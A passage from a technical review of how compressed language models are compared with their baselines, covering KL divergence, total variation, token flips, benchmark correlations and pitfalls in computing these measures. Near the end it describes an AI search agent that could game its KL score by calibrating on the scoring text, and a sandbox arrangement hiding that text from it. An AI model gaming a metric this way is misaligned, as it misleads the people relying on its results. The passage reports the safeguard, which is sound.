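Total variation was far more accurate than KL divergence on all three models, although the results for Mistral-Nemo missed the target. The 8-bit floating-point format FP8 remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers. Total variation also did better in a further experiment, in which a small model drafted tokens for a larger one to check.

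An independent study found clearer limits. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that picks one of several named options instead of writing text. They divided the share of changed decisions by total variation:

| Kind of compression | Questions like those in training | Unfamiliar benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | 0.92 | 1.83 |
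| Deleting layers | 0.07 | 0.59 |

The result for rounding on familiar questions agrees with Felicio's, but the result for deleting layers is very different. With seven layers deleted, the model's average confidence in its top option fell from 92% to 35%, so a large share of the probability moved, but the top option usually stayed the same. Such a uniform loss of confidence is unlike random noise, so Felicio's explanation gives no reason to expect a ratio near 1.

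On unfamiliar questions, the ratio for rounding rose to 1.83, so treating total variation as the flip rate would miss almost half of the changed decisions. Khan and Tiwari had predicted a ratio below 0.6. They suggest that near-ties caused the increase, though they didn't test this separately. The top option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up on 59% of the unfamiliar questions, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. Laya chooses among a handful of options, so it may lack the many unlikely tokens whose probability changes lower the ratio in a language model.

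Given these failures, Felicio advises anyone who can run both models on their own prompts to count the flips directly, which takes no more computation than a divergence. Felicio considers KL divergence good enough for ranking methods on one model and one text, preferably reported with total variation to give a sense of scale. Felicio recommends publishing total variation separately for each kind of text when readers will compare the figures across reports.

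## Whether a model closer to its baseline performs better

People who choose between compressed versions of a model often pick the one with the lowest KL divergence, because running benchmarks on all of them takes a lot of computing time. This weeds out badly damaged versions. Among lightly compressed versions, which most people choose between, the largest direct test found no reliable link between KL divergence and benchmark scores. Another group found that scores fall steadily as KL divergence rises, and built a compression method on that finding. Both findings could be right, because near the baseline the expected drop in scores is smaller than the noise in them.

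### A test on 69 compressed models

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialised for code. All were public downloads with 1.9 to 9.8 bits per weight. Each version's composite score was the plain average of its results on seven or eight benchmarks, including tests of coding, tool use, instruction following and mathematics. The team measured KL divergence on Wikipedia text.

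The table gives the rank correlation between KL divergence and composite score. A value of −1 would mean that a version closer to the baseline always scored higher.

| Versions compared | Qwen3.6 (number; 95% interval) | Devstral (number; 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28; −0.89 to −0.39) | −0.86 (41; −0.95 to −0.68) |
| Low KL divergence | +0.00 (17; −0.53 to +0.54) | −0.24 (16; −0.63 to +0.33) |
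| High KL divergence | −0.80 (11; −1.00 to −0.29) | −0.94 (25; −0.99 to −0.81) |
| At least 99% of the baseline's score | −0.07 (18; −0.55 to +0.47) | −0.23 (22; −0.63 to +0.29) |

The strong overall correlations come mainly from damaged versions. For example, the most compressed Devstral had a KL divergence of 3.5 nats and scored 9%, while the good versions scored about 70%, so rejecting it doesn't require a precise measure.

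Nikolić and colleagues call the low-divergence group the "silent zone". It ends at 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. They set these limits where the correlation inside the zone was not statistically significant, so the lack of a significant correlation there is partly a result of how they drew the zone.

To check this, they defined the zone by quality instead, keeping every version that scored at least 99% of the baseline's score. The correlations stayed weak. This definition avoids the circularity, but it selects versions with similar scores, which leaves little difference in score for KL divergence to explain. When they allowed a loss of 2%, the Devstral correlation became −0.41 and just reached significance. When they allowed 2.5% for Qwen, the correlation was −0.55.

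They also tried 14 variants of the measure, including the median and extreme values of KL divergence, three versions of perplexity, the share of unchanged top tokens, longer passages and text closer to real use. Near the baseline, none had a correlation stronger than 0.25 in either direction, so the result doesn't depend on one formula or on Wikipedia text. But the variants aren't independent tests, because they all use the same composite scores. If those scores are too noisy to rank the models, every variant will fail.

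On single benchmarks, Qwen versions closer to the baseline tended to score higher on MMLU (correlation −0.54) and, when the model could reason before answering, on GSM8K-v, which presents school mathematics problems as pictures (−0.51). MMLU doesn't count towards Qwen's composite because the model often didn't follow the required answer format. For Devstral, no single benchmark gave a significant correlation near the baseline, though seven of the eight correlations were negative.

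All four authors work for ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models, including 18 of the 69 in the study. The company gains if buyers look at scores instead of KL divergence. Its 4.15-bit Qwen has the highest composite score of all 28, although its KL divergence is 0.050, compared with 0.033 for a competitor's version of almost the same size. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) also reports that a later set of models did better on benchmarks than their KL divergence suggested.

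The paper lists the KL divergence and score of every version, so readers can check how much ByteShape's own models affect the correlation. Two of the 17 near-baseline Qwen versions are ByteShape's. Without them, the correlation changes from zero to about −0.28, close to the −0.24 for Devstral, which has no ByteShape versions near its baseline. Neither value is significant with so few models.

### Volume and direction

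Nikolić and colleagues explain their result by separating how many answers flip from whether the flips help. Call the number of flips the volume, and let f be the share of flips that are gains. There are then f × volume gains and (1 − f) × volume losses, so for N questions their identity for gains and losses becomes

new score = old score + volume × (2f − 1) / N

In the earlier example of 30 gains and 50 losses in 1,000 questions, f is 0.375. The score changes by 80 × (−0.25) / 1,000 = −0.02, a fall of 2 percentage points. If f is 0.5, the score stays the same however many answers flip. The formula is only approximate for MMLU and BFCL, whose official scores average over categories.

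KL divergence turned out to track the volume well and the direction poorly:

| Rank correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen3.6, near baseline | Qwen3.6, all | Devstral, near baseline | Devstral, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of flips | +0.94 | +0.97 | +0.55 | +0.92 |
| Share of flips that are gains (f) | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.86 |

Across all versions, those with a higher KL divergence tend to have more flips, and a larger share of those flips are losses, so the score falls for both reasons. Among versions near the baseline, KL divergence is clearly linked only to the number of flips.

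Closeness can still matter near the baseline. If f is usually a little below 0.5, flips lower accuracy on average, and a model with fewer flips will lose less. At f = 0.45, 80 flips in 1,000 questions lower accuracy by 0.8 points and 40 flips lower it by 0.4. Closeness stops mattering only if f averages exactly 0.5. Kübler and colleagues' results include both cases, with an f of about 0.43 for the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 for the FP8 version.

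A single benchmark is rarely enough to separate these cases. With 80 flips, the standard error of f is about 0.056, so a true value of 0.45 is hard to distinguish from 0.5.

Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the direction of the correlation depends on the task. A program can be written in many ways that all work, whereas a small change early in a mathematical solution can make the rest wrong. That would explain why closer versions did better on the picture problems, but it doesn't fit the other mathematics tests, where the near-baseline correlations had the wrong sign (+0.11 for Qwen on GSM8K and +0.30 for Devstral on MATH-500).

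### One coding problem at a time

An average over Wikipedia text may miss a link between KL divergence and performance, so Nikolić and colleagues also measured KL divergence on the answers to individual problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For five near-baseline Qwen versions, typical KL divergence was 8% to 22% higher on problems that the version failed than on those it passed. This small difference may have little to do with compression. Models are less certain on hard problems, and compression changes uncertain predictions most, so hard problems would have both more failures and higher KL divergence.

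They then tested whether KL divergence could pick the better of two models for each problem. They paired ByteShape's 3.93-bit Qwen with each of five other versions and looked at the problems that only one model in each pair solved, which numbered 163 to 190. The model with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that had solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

This test is weaker evidence than five separate tests would be, because all five comparisons involve the same unusual model, ByteShape's. On Wikipedia text, its KL divergence was 0.069, at least twice that of each of the other five models. If it was also higher on most coding problems, the rule nearly always picked the other model, and the rule's success rate mostly reflects how often the other model beat ByteShape's. The result would then mean that the ByteShape model was slightly better at these problems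 than five versions closer to the baseline, which is still evidence against ranking models by KL divergence.

On 71 problems that the baseline failed and only one model in a pair solved, picking the model closer to the baseline was right 41% of the time. This rule should do badly on problems the baseline gets wrong, because it favours the model that more closely resembles the baseline.

### Evidence that scores fall with distance

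Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. Scores stayed near the baseline while KL divergence was below about 0.01 nats, then fell. Mathematics and code suffered earliest and retrieval held up longest. Near the baseline, they describe the average loss as a straight line:

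share of baseline score kept ≈ 1 − α × KL divergence

The slope α, the fraction of the baseline's score lost per unit of KL divergence, differs between models, so it is estimated for each model by testing one compressed copy. Suppose a plain 4-bit copy has a KL divergence of 0.03 and keeps 98% of the baseline's score. Then α is 0.02 / 0.03, or about 0.67. To keep 99%, a copy needs a KL divergence of at most 0.01 / 0.67, or about 0.015.

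The paper's method, SLQ, then searches for the smallest model that meets this limit. It measures how much the output changes when each group of layers gets fewer bits, and gives more bits to the sensitive groups. The search can target a *task-lossless* model, which keeps its benchmark scores within sampling noise, in practice at least 99% of the baseline's average. It can instead target a *distribution-lossless* model, which must also keep its output probabilities practically the same, with an expected acceptance rate of about 0.99.

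| Model | Task-lossless: bits per weight | Score kept | Distribution-lossless: bits per weight | Score kept | Ordinary 4-bit version: score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 100.3% | 5.70 | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 99.6% | 4.98 | 100.3% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 99.1% | 5.19 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 99.1% | 6.55 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Keeping the model's probabilities close to the baseline's took 1 to 3 more bits per weight than preserving its scores. The method met its 99% target on all four models, so the straight-line rule worked in practice. But the version closer to the baseline didn't always perform better. The distribution-lossless Qwen3-8B kept 99.3% of the baseline's score, while the smaller task-lossless version kept 100.3%.

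KL divergence and scores were also bound to be related in the noise experiment, because adding more noise of the same kind moves a model further from its baseline and eventually damages it. A buyer has the harder task of comparing versions made by different methods, often at about the same distance from the baseline.

Results for Llama-3.3-70B show how the rule can go wrong in that case. Helcig and colleagues tested two public 4-bit versions, made with the YAQA and QTIP methods. The YAQA version was closer to the baseline, with a KL divergence of 0.0150 against 0.0244, but it kept 99.5% of the baseline's score while the QTIP version kept 99.9%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but α depends heavily on it. If α is calculated from the YAQA version, it is 0.33, and a model could have a KL divergence of up to 0.03 and still keep 99% of its score. The limit would be 0.24, eight times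 as high, if α were calculated from the QTIP version. Their safeguard checks whether they predicted KL divergence correctly, so it wouldn't catch an error in the benchmark score.

A cleaner comparison in the same paper changes only the grid of values to which the weights are rounded. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centred on zero has to cover −1.2 to 1.2. Its steps are 20% wider than those of a grid fitted to the weights, which makes the variance of the rounding errors 44% larger. At 4 bits, the centred grid changed more of Llama-3.1-8B's top tokens than the fitted one. On 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions answered with a single letter, the model scored 14.9% with the centred grid, 16.0% with the fitted one and 18.1% without compression. The 1.1-point gap between the grids is probably real, because its standard error would be 0.4 points even if 20% of the answers differed. So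 smaller errors do seem to help when the method and size stay the same.

*QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared compression methods using 44 pairs of compressed models, and measured KL divergence on reasoning that the original model had written. The model with the lower KL divergence was more accurate in 36 pairs (82%). The model with the lower error in individual layers, which many compression methods try to minimise, was more accurate in 32 pairs (73%). The difference of four pairs is small, but both measures predicted accuracy clearly better than chance.

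The pairs included 3-bit models, which can differ greatly in accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B at 3 bits, GPTQ was 12.3 points more accurate than AWQ. A measure can do well on such pairs and still fail on nearly equal ones, as happened in the study of Qwen3.6 and Devstral.

Li and colleagues also used KL divergence to choose models. An AI agent tried many combinations of compression methods, kept those with low KL divergence and generated long answers from a few of them to catch failures such as endless repetition. Across four reasoning models, the chosen versions beat the best public alternatives by an average of 0.9 points with 4-bit weights and 2.2 points with 3-bit weights. KL divergence can't account for all of the improvement, because the agent also checked long answers and had 21 methods to combine. But it was useful for narrowing the search, since scoring a candidate took minutes and a full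 benchmark run took 23 to 86 GPU-hours.

Other researchers sometimes cite this kind of evidence too broadly. *G2PTQ* (2026), which presents another compression method, cites Dutta and colleagues and Helcig and colleagues for a strong correlation between KL divergence and accuracy. It prefers KL divergence at 4 bits because accuracy scores are noisy and barely fall there. But that noise also makes the correlation hard to confirm at 4 bits. Dutta and colleagues did find a link between flips and MT-Bench scores, but only in their larger models.

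### Longer reasoning with the same score

A model can keep its score and still take longer to reach its answers. Helcig and colleagues counted the tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote as reasoning on 1,319 GSM8K problems, with three attempts at each:

| Version | Bits per weight | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 2,051 | 94.1% |
| Distribution-lossless | 5.70 | 2,051 | 93.8% |
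| Task-lossless | 4.72 | 2,097 | 94.7% |
| Ordinary 4-bit | 4 | 2,111 | 94.6% |

The two more compressed versions were no less accurate, but they used 2.2% and 2.9% more reasoning tokens. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.00001). The increase was just as large on problems that both the baseline and the compressed version solved every time, so extra failures don't explain it.

No user would notice an increase of 2% or 3%, since the same model's reasoning on the same problem varies by about 19% between attempts, but it would raise costs for a company that serves millions of requests. Staying close to the baseline therefore has a small advantage that accuracy doesn't measure, though the evidence comes from one model and one benchmark.

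Heavier compression makes the problem much worse. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model to 3 bits with AWQ. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong solutions, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The 16-bit model did this in 19 of its 72 wrong solutions. With 8-bit compression, or with 4-bit weights alone, the reasoning stayed close to its original length.

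Lotfi and colleagues found the highest KL divergence at words that a model uses when it starts to reconsider, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the lowest at mathematical symbols and formatting. When they lowered the logits of 50 hesitation words, the reasoning became 12% to 23% shorter on average, with the same or better accuracy overall. Lowering the logits of the 50 tokens with the lowest KL divergence instead made the reasoning up to 41% longer and cut accuracy by up to 9.5%.

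This fits Migdał's objection that an average over tokens mixes harmless changes with harmful ones.

### Two pruned models at the same distance

Felicio gives the most extreme example of two models that are equally far from their baseline but score differently. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda also uses the size of the values that each weight multiplies, so it can keep a small weight that has a large effect. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with both methods and compared versions with the same KL divergence on GSM8K (0.10 nats) and nearly the same token flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

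Felicio gives no margin of error, and the small gain could be luck. The 38-point gap is too large to be luck, even if the test had only 100 questions. So neither KL divergence nor the number of changed tokens was enough to distinguish a badly damaged model from a working one.

The flips may have occurred on different kinds of tokens, as in the reasoning models above. The magnitude-pruned model may also have made errors when generating freely, such as repeating itself, that teacher forcing would not reveal. The paper doesn't test either explanation. This one pair of models shows that a buyer shouldn't compare different compression methods by KL divergence alone, though it can't show how common such cases are.

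### Can both findings be right?

Nikolić and colleagues' tables contain enough data to check whether the straight-line rule could hold near the baseline without their noticing. Their 99% and 99.5% cut-offs imply baseline scores of about 72.1% for Qwen and 69.7% for Devstral. The near-baseline versions average 72.1% and 69.6%, almost the same as the baselines, so there is little loss for KL divergence to predict.

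For both models, a straight line from the baseline score through the scores of the more damaged versions (those beyond the near-baseline zone, up to 0.3 nats) falls by about 19 points per nat. If the same slope applied within the near-baseline zone, the nearest and furthest Qwens there would differ by only about 1 point, and the nearest and furthest Devstrals by 0.5.

The scores aren't precise enough to show such differences. Two publishers, Unsloth and Bartowski, released Devstral in six of the same formats, with almost identical KL divergence:

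| Format | KL divergence (Unsloth, Bartowski) | Composite score (Unsloth, Bartowski) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6_K | 0.0027, 0.0027 | 71.1%, 69.7% | 1.4 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.0070, 0.0071 | 69.0%, 69.2% | 0.2 |
| Q5_K_S | 0.0084, 0.0086 | 69.5%, 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0222, 0.0219 | 69.6%, 69.4% | 0.2 |
| IQ4_NL | 0.0279, 0.0278 | 69.6%, 68.5% | 1.1 |
| IQ4_XS | 0.0286, 0.0284 | 69.7%, 69.1% | 0.6 |

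The typical gap (the root mean square) is 0.8 points, more than the straight line predicts for the whole near-baseline zone. Some of these gaps may be real differences in quality, but KL divergence can't explain them because both versions have the same value.

If the straight line held, this much scatter would leave a correlation of only about −0.3 among the 16 near-baseline Devstrals. Nikolić and colleagues found −0.24. For the 17 Qwens, the expected correlation is about −0.5 and they found zero, a difference about as large as chance could plausibly produce. Without ByteShape's two models, the expected correlation is −0.4 and the observed one is −0.28. The Devstral results therefore fit the straight line about as well as they fit no relation, and the Qwen results are some evidence against the line.

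ByteShape's high-scoring Qwen is inconclusive evidence, because it scored 1 point above its group's average, about what the luckiest of 17 equally good models would score with this much noise. The company's newer tests on Qwen3.8 27B have similar scatter. Seven Unsloth versions between 4.1 and 6.1 bits scored from 97.0% to 99.2% of the baseline, and the smallest of them did best. ByteShape's own 3.84-bit model scored 99.6%. Alistarh's group also releases quantized models, which ByteShape lists as competitors, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

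Most likely, models closer to their baseline are slightly better on average, but by less than these benchmarks can detect. This relation is probably stronger among models compressed with the same method. Between methods, differences in where the probabilities move can matter more than closeness, as the two pruned Gemmas show.

Researchers could settle the question by compressing one model with four methods and adjusting each to reach KL divergences of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 nats from the baseline on the same text. If benchmark scores fell as KL divergence rose within each method, and methods at the same divergence scored alike, KL divergence would be a sound way to rank models. If methods at the same divergence scored differently, buyers would still need benchmarks to choose between them.

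The test would need many questions. On the straight line, a difference of 0.02 nats corresponds to a loss of about 0.4 points. If the two models differed on 8% of questions, detecting that loss with McNemar's test would take about 31,000 questions by Singh's formula, only a little more than Kübler and colleagues used. Testing reasoning models this way would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues needed 23 to 86 GPU-hours for about ten thousand long answers, so twelve compressed models with 31,000 answers each would take roughly 900 to 3,200 GPU-hours.

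## How the measurement is made, and how it can mislead

The groups cited above measured KL divergence in different ways, and these choices can affect the result more than the compression method does. Athmaram and colleagues measured 0.237 nats for a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B in one setup and 0.063 in another that differed only in a sampling setting.

### The procedure

A basic measurement takes four steps:

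1. Choose a text and split it into tokens.
2. Run the baseline over the text and store its next-token distribution at every position.
3. Run the compressed model over exactly the same tokens.
4. Compute the KL divergence at each position and average the results.

Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026), in *SHq*, used this procedure to compare ways of rounding weights. They used about 500,000 tokens of text from educational web pages, split into 245 windows of 2,048 tokens. The baseline needs to run only once, so each further candidate takes little extra compute. Li and colleagues ran each candidate in the serving software that users would run, because it can add errors. In one format, for example, the software stores the scales in 8 bits, although the compression method assumed 16.

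Storing the baseline's probabilities can take a lot of disk space. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so one distribution takes about 485 KB at 16 bits per token, and a million positions take roughly 500 GB. Nikolić and colleagues also tried keeping only the 60 most probable tokens. With 4 bytes for each token's ID and 4 for its log-probability, that takes 480 bytes per position, about a thousandth of the space the full distribution needs.

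The discarded tokens still hold some probability. Li and colleagues keep 128 tokens and treat all the others as one extra token. This merging can lower KL divergence but cannot raise it, as when Qamar and colleagues merge tokens into answers. The effect was small: the merged tokens held less than 0.05% of the baseline's probability on average, and for nine compressed models the measured divergence was at most 0.4% below the value computed over all tokens.

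Nikolić and colleagues instead rescale each model's top 60 probabilities to add up to one. If a token is in the baseline's top 60 but not in the compressed model's, they give it a fixed log-probability of −10, which is a probability of about 0.00005. This keeps the divergence finite but can exaggerate a small change, so merging the remaining tokens is the safer shortcut. Suppose the baseline gives its 60th token a probability of 0.0010, and the compressed model gives it 0.0009, which puts it in 61st place. That token adds about 0.0001 nats to the full KL divergence but 0.0031 to their version.

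Removing tokens has a much larger effect when the two models remove different ones. Many chat systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. Athmaram and colleagues apply this filter to both models, because users only see tokens that pass it. If the compressed model's filter removes a token that the baseline keeps, KL divergence becomes infinite, so they mix a tiny uniform probability into both distributions.

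The weight given to the added uniform distribution is arbitrary, and it changes the KL divergence. The 3-bit Qwen3-4B's filter removed one of the baseline's tokens at 14.5% of positions. The model's KL divergence was 1.34 nats with a uniform weight of one in a thousand and 1.79 nats with a weight of one in a million. With the compressed model's filter off, it was 0.55 nats at both weights. Turning off the filter also lowered the 4-bit model's KL divergence, from 0.237 to 0.063 nats.

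### The text and the positions that count

For their main results, Nikolić and colleagues used Wikipedia articles in windows of 512 tokens. Encyclopedia text is easy to obtain, but few people ask a chat model to continue an article. Li and colleagues used the baseline model's own answers to prompts in mathematics, science, code, writing and planning. This text is closer to real use, and it includes the long reasoning that some models write before they answer.

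The kind of text used to measure KL divergence hardly matters for telling good versions from badly damaged ones. Across all 28 Qwen versions, the rank correlation between KL divergence and benchmark scores was −0.72 on Wikipedia text and −0.73 on answers. Windows of 8,192 tokens also gave −0.72. But the KL value itself depends on the text, and Felicio found that the number of token flips corresponding to a given value does too.

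KL divergence can differ even between two samples of the same kind of text. On positions from 64 held-out mathematics questions, Athmaram and colleagues measured 1.49 nats for their 3-bit model and 0.72 for a 4-bit one. On 64 fresh questions, the values were 1.35 and 0.79. One fell and the other rose, each by roughly 10%. Small differences between values from different samples therefore mean very little.

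A chat transcript also contains the user's prompt, which the model never has to write. In their response-only version, Nikolić and colleagues give both models the whole prompt but average only over the positions that predict an answer token, starting with the last position of the prompt. Suppose a transcript has 900 prompt tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 and 100 answer tokens with an average of 0.05. Averaging over the whole transcript gives 0.014 instead of 0.05. When a model summarises long documents, including the prompt would hide most of the change in its answers.

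The mean can also depend on very few positions. If 99 positions have a divergence of 0.01 and one has a divergence of 3, the mean is 0.04 and the median is 0.01. The median doesn't reflect the position where the model changed most, which may be where an answer goes wrong. The 99th percentile shows how large the worst changes are. Across all the Qwen versions, its correlation with benchmark scores was −0.75, compared with −0.69 for the median. This small advantage didn't help with versions near the baseline.

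### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Forward KL divergence, the usual version, weights each token by the baseline's probability, while reverse KL divergence weights it by the compressed model's. The forward version is especially sensitive to token flips. In Athmaram and colleagues' 3-bit model, the top token changed at 17% of positions, and those positions accounted for 81% of the forward KL divergence at a temperature of 0.6. The divergence averaged 7.0 nats where the top token changed and 0.35 nats where it didn't. These values include the penalty for removed tokens.

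The choice of direction matters most when someone uses KL divergence to correct a model. Suppose compression has moved the top choice from A to B, and an engineer adjusts the temperature to bring the model closer to its baseline:

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | | |
| Compressed | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.82 | 1.54 |
| Compressed, temperature halved | 0.237 | 0.658 | 0.105 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
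| Compressed, temperature doubled | 0.322 | 0.415 | 0.263 | 0.78 | 1.73 |

Forward and reverse KL lead to opposite temperature corrections. Raising the temperature returns some probability to A, which lowers forward KL. Lowering it takes probability away from C, which the baseline almost rules out, and this lowers reverse KL.

Athmaram and colleagues trained small networks to choose the 3-bit model's temperature and top-p setting at every token. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 23% to 39% when they trained with forward KL, but fell to 11% with reverse KL. Most of the gain came from breaking out of endless repetition, which a higher temperature makes easier.

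On short news summaries, where the model didn't get stuck, reverse KL worked better. At a temperature of 0.3, 50% of the baseline's summaries and 72% of the compressed model's were unique. Training with reverse KL lowered the compressed model's share to 63%, while forward KL raised it to 99%. Neither direction is better for every purpose, so a report should name the one it uses.

### Rounding errors in the software

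KL divergence can't be negative, but users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, have reported negative values since 2019. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, from November 2026, traces them to rounding errors that are worst when the two distributions are nearly the same.

Suppose the baseline gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the compressed model gives them 0.601 and 0.399. The two terms of the KL sum are about −0.000999 and +0.001001, so the KL divergence is about 0.000002. The common 16-bit format FP16 keeps only about three significant digits, so it can store the logarithm of 0.6 with an error of up to 0.00024, which is more than a hundred times the correct KL divergence.

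The paper measured the effect on two 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and 16-bit arithmetic:

| Way of computing KL divergence | Error in the mean, GPTQ | Error in the mean, simple rounding |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's loss function, `kl_div` | −19.0% | −4.4% |
| The same function with its "mean" option | returns 0 | returns 0 |
| PyTorch's function for categorical distributions | infinite | infinite |
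| `kl_div` with its arithmetic repaired | +16.5% | +4.4% |
| Directly from the logits | 0.0% | 0.0% |

`kl_div` returned negative values at 30% of the GPTQ model's positions and 12% of the other model's. The categorical function returned infinity at almost every position, because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for the 16-bit format and became zero. Repairing `kl_div` didn't solve the problem, because the probabilities it receives have already lost precision. Replacing negative values with zero, which is the standard advice, leaves the errors in the positive values.

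The solution is to start from the logits and use a formula in which nothing cancels between tokens. Let w_v be the logarithm of P(v)/Q(v), which the software works out from differences between the two models' logits. Then

KL = Σ_v Q(v) × ( w_v exp(w_v) − exp(w_v) + 1 )

This equals the usual sum, but none of its terms can be negative. In the example, the terms are about 0.0000008 and 0.0000013. When w_v is very close to zero, the expression in brackets would lose precision, so the software replaces it with a series.

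These errors matter most for 16-bit calculations. In the paper's wider tests on standard probability distributions, errors of 1% or more became common once KL divergence fell to about 0.001 in 16 bits, but only at about 0.0000001 in 32 bits. A lightly compressed model can easily have a KL divergence low enough for such errors to be common in 16 bits.

Some engineers also use KL divergence to find which layers compression affects most, and the values for single layers are even smaller. In 16 bits, `kl_div` gave a negative average for 24 of the model's 28 layers. The most common settings still identified the right layers to protect. The categorical function in BF16, another 16-bit format, gave four wrong layers out of eight, which raised the finished model's true KL divergence by 9.8%.

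Computing from the logits doesn't help if the model has already rounded them. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125. Logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20, so the software has to break the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the lower ID. A tiny change that pushes one logit over a rounding boundary can cause a token flip.

In the earlier example, 2% of positions had a lead below 0.1. If the top logits lie between 16 and 32, BF16 would produce a tie at about 1.25% of positions. That many ties could noticeably distort the flip count for a lightly compressed model that flips only 1% or 2% of its tokens. Helcig and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the output layer and the softmax in 32 bits.

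### Differences too small to read

Comparisons can mislead even when the calculation is correct. Helcig and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ four times, changing only the type of GPU or the number of weight columns that GPTQ processes together. Either change alters the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. Small differences then spread because GPTQ adjusts later weights to make up for earlier errors. In each of the other three runs, 41% to 42% of the weights differed from those in the first run.

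Two of those three models had a KL divergence 1.2% to 1.6% lower than the first model's. The third model's was more than 5% higher, but one of the 245 windows of text caused the whole increase. Without that window, the third model's KL divergence was 1.4% lower than the first's.

Scoring the same weights on three types of GPU changed the result by less than 0.5%, so the variation came mostly from building the model. Li and colleagues found the same. Their values were identical when they scored the same model twice, but changed by 0.5% to 1.6% when they rebuilt a model with a different sample of calibration text, which a compression method uses to limit damage to the model.

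Helcig and colleagues therefore interpret a difference only if it is at least 3% and its 95% interval excludes zero. To find the interval, they repeat the following 10,000 times: draw 245 windows at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference. The 5% increase met the 3% threshold, but its interval included zero.

The 3% rule is mainly for comparing methods. If one downloaded model has a KL divergence 2% lower than another on the same text, it may well be slightly closer to the baseline on that text. But the order might reverse if both publishers rebuilt their models using the same methods. A 2% difference should matter little when choosing a model, because KL divergence ranks models near the baseline poorly.

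### When KL divergence is also the target

Some tools choose the compression settings that give the lowest KL divergence on a calibration text. The KL divergence measured on that text is then too favourable, because the settings may happen to suit that text.

RCO, one such tool, chooses how many bits each layer gets while keeping the average fixed. It starts with a probability for each bit width in each layer and draws combinations that meet the average. It then measures their KL divergence and shifts the probabilities towards combinations with lower divergence. Helcig and colleagues ran it for 600 steps with widths from 2 to 6 bits, then measured the finished models on separate text. The table shows some results at an average of 4 bits. INT means evenly spaced rounding levels, NF means levels designed for normally distributed weights, and SH is the team's own adjustable set of levels.

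| Model, levels and method | KL divergence, same width everywhere | KL divergence, widths chosen by RCO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, INT, GPTQ | 0.0333 | 0.0230 | −31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SH, GPTQ | 0.0199 | 0.0167 | −16% |
| Qwen3-8B, SH, GPTQ | 0.0145 | 0.0136 | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B, SH, simple rounding | 0.0184 | 0.0204 | +11% |
| Qwen3-8B, NF, simple rounding | 0.0216 | 0.0288 | +33% |

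RCO helped every model compressed with GPTQ. With simple rounding, it made two Qwen3-8B models worse, even though it could have kept 4 bits everywhere. RCO may have fitted the calibration text too closely, or 600 steps may have been too few. One window of text again caused the 11% increase, but the paper gives no such explanation for the 33% increase.

A model can also have a lower KL divergence on separate text and still score lower on benchmarks. Helcig and colleagues chose the SH levels by KL divergence, and the SH version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compressed to 2 bits with GPTQ, had a KL divergence of 0.208 nats, compared with 0.241 for INT. But INT scored 1.2 points higher on average over six benchmarks, a statistically significant difference. In the paper's other comparisons with statistically significant score differences, however, the SH model had both the lower KL divergence and the higher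 score.

In Li and colleagues' QDA system, an AI agent searches at a fixed bit width. It could lower its KL divergence without improving the model if it calibrated on the text used for scoring. To prevent this, the scoring program runs outside the agent's sandbox and returns only KL values, and the agent never sees the scoring text or the final benchmarks. Its log marks two candidates as tied when they differ by less than the variation between rebuilds. An agent that scores dozens of candidates on one hidden text can still end up with one that happens to suit that text.

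Measuring on hidden text also doesn't test how a model continues from its own mistakes. In one search, calibrating Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the baseline's own answers lowered its KL divergence by 30%. But when the agent had this version write full answers to hard problems, 12 of 191 hit the length limit, compared with 3 for the baseline. Most of the 12 were programming answers stuck in a loop of debugging steps. The agent then trained the model's scales on 1,200 of its own long answers, and the final version beat the best public alternative by 1.3 points.

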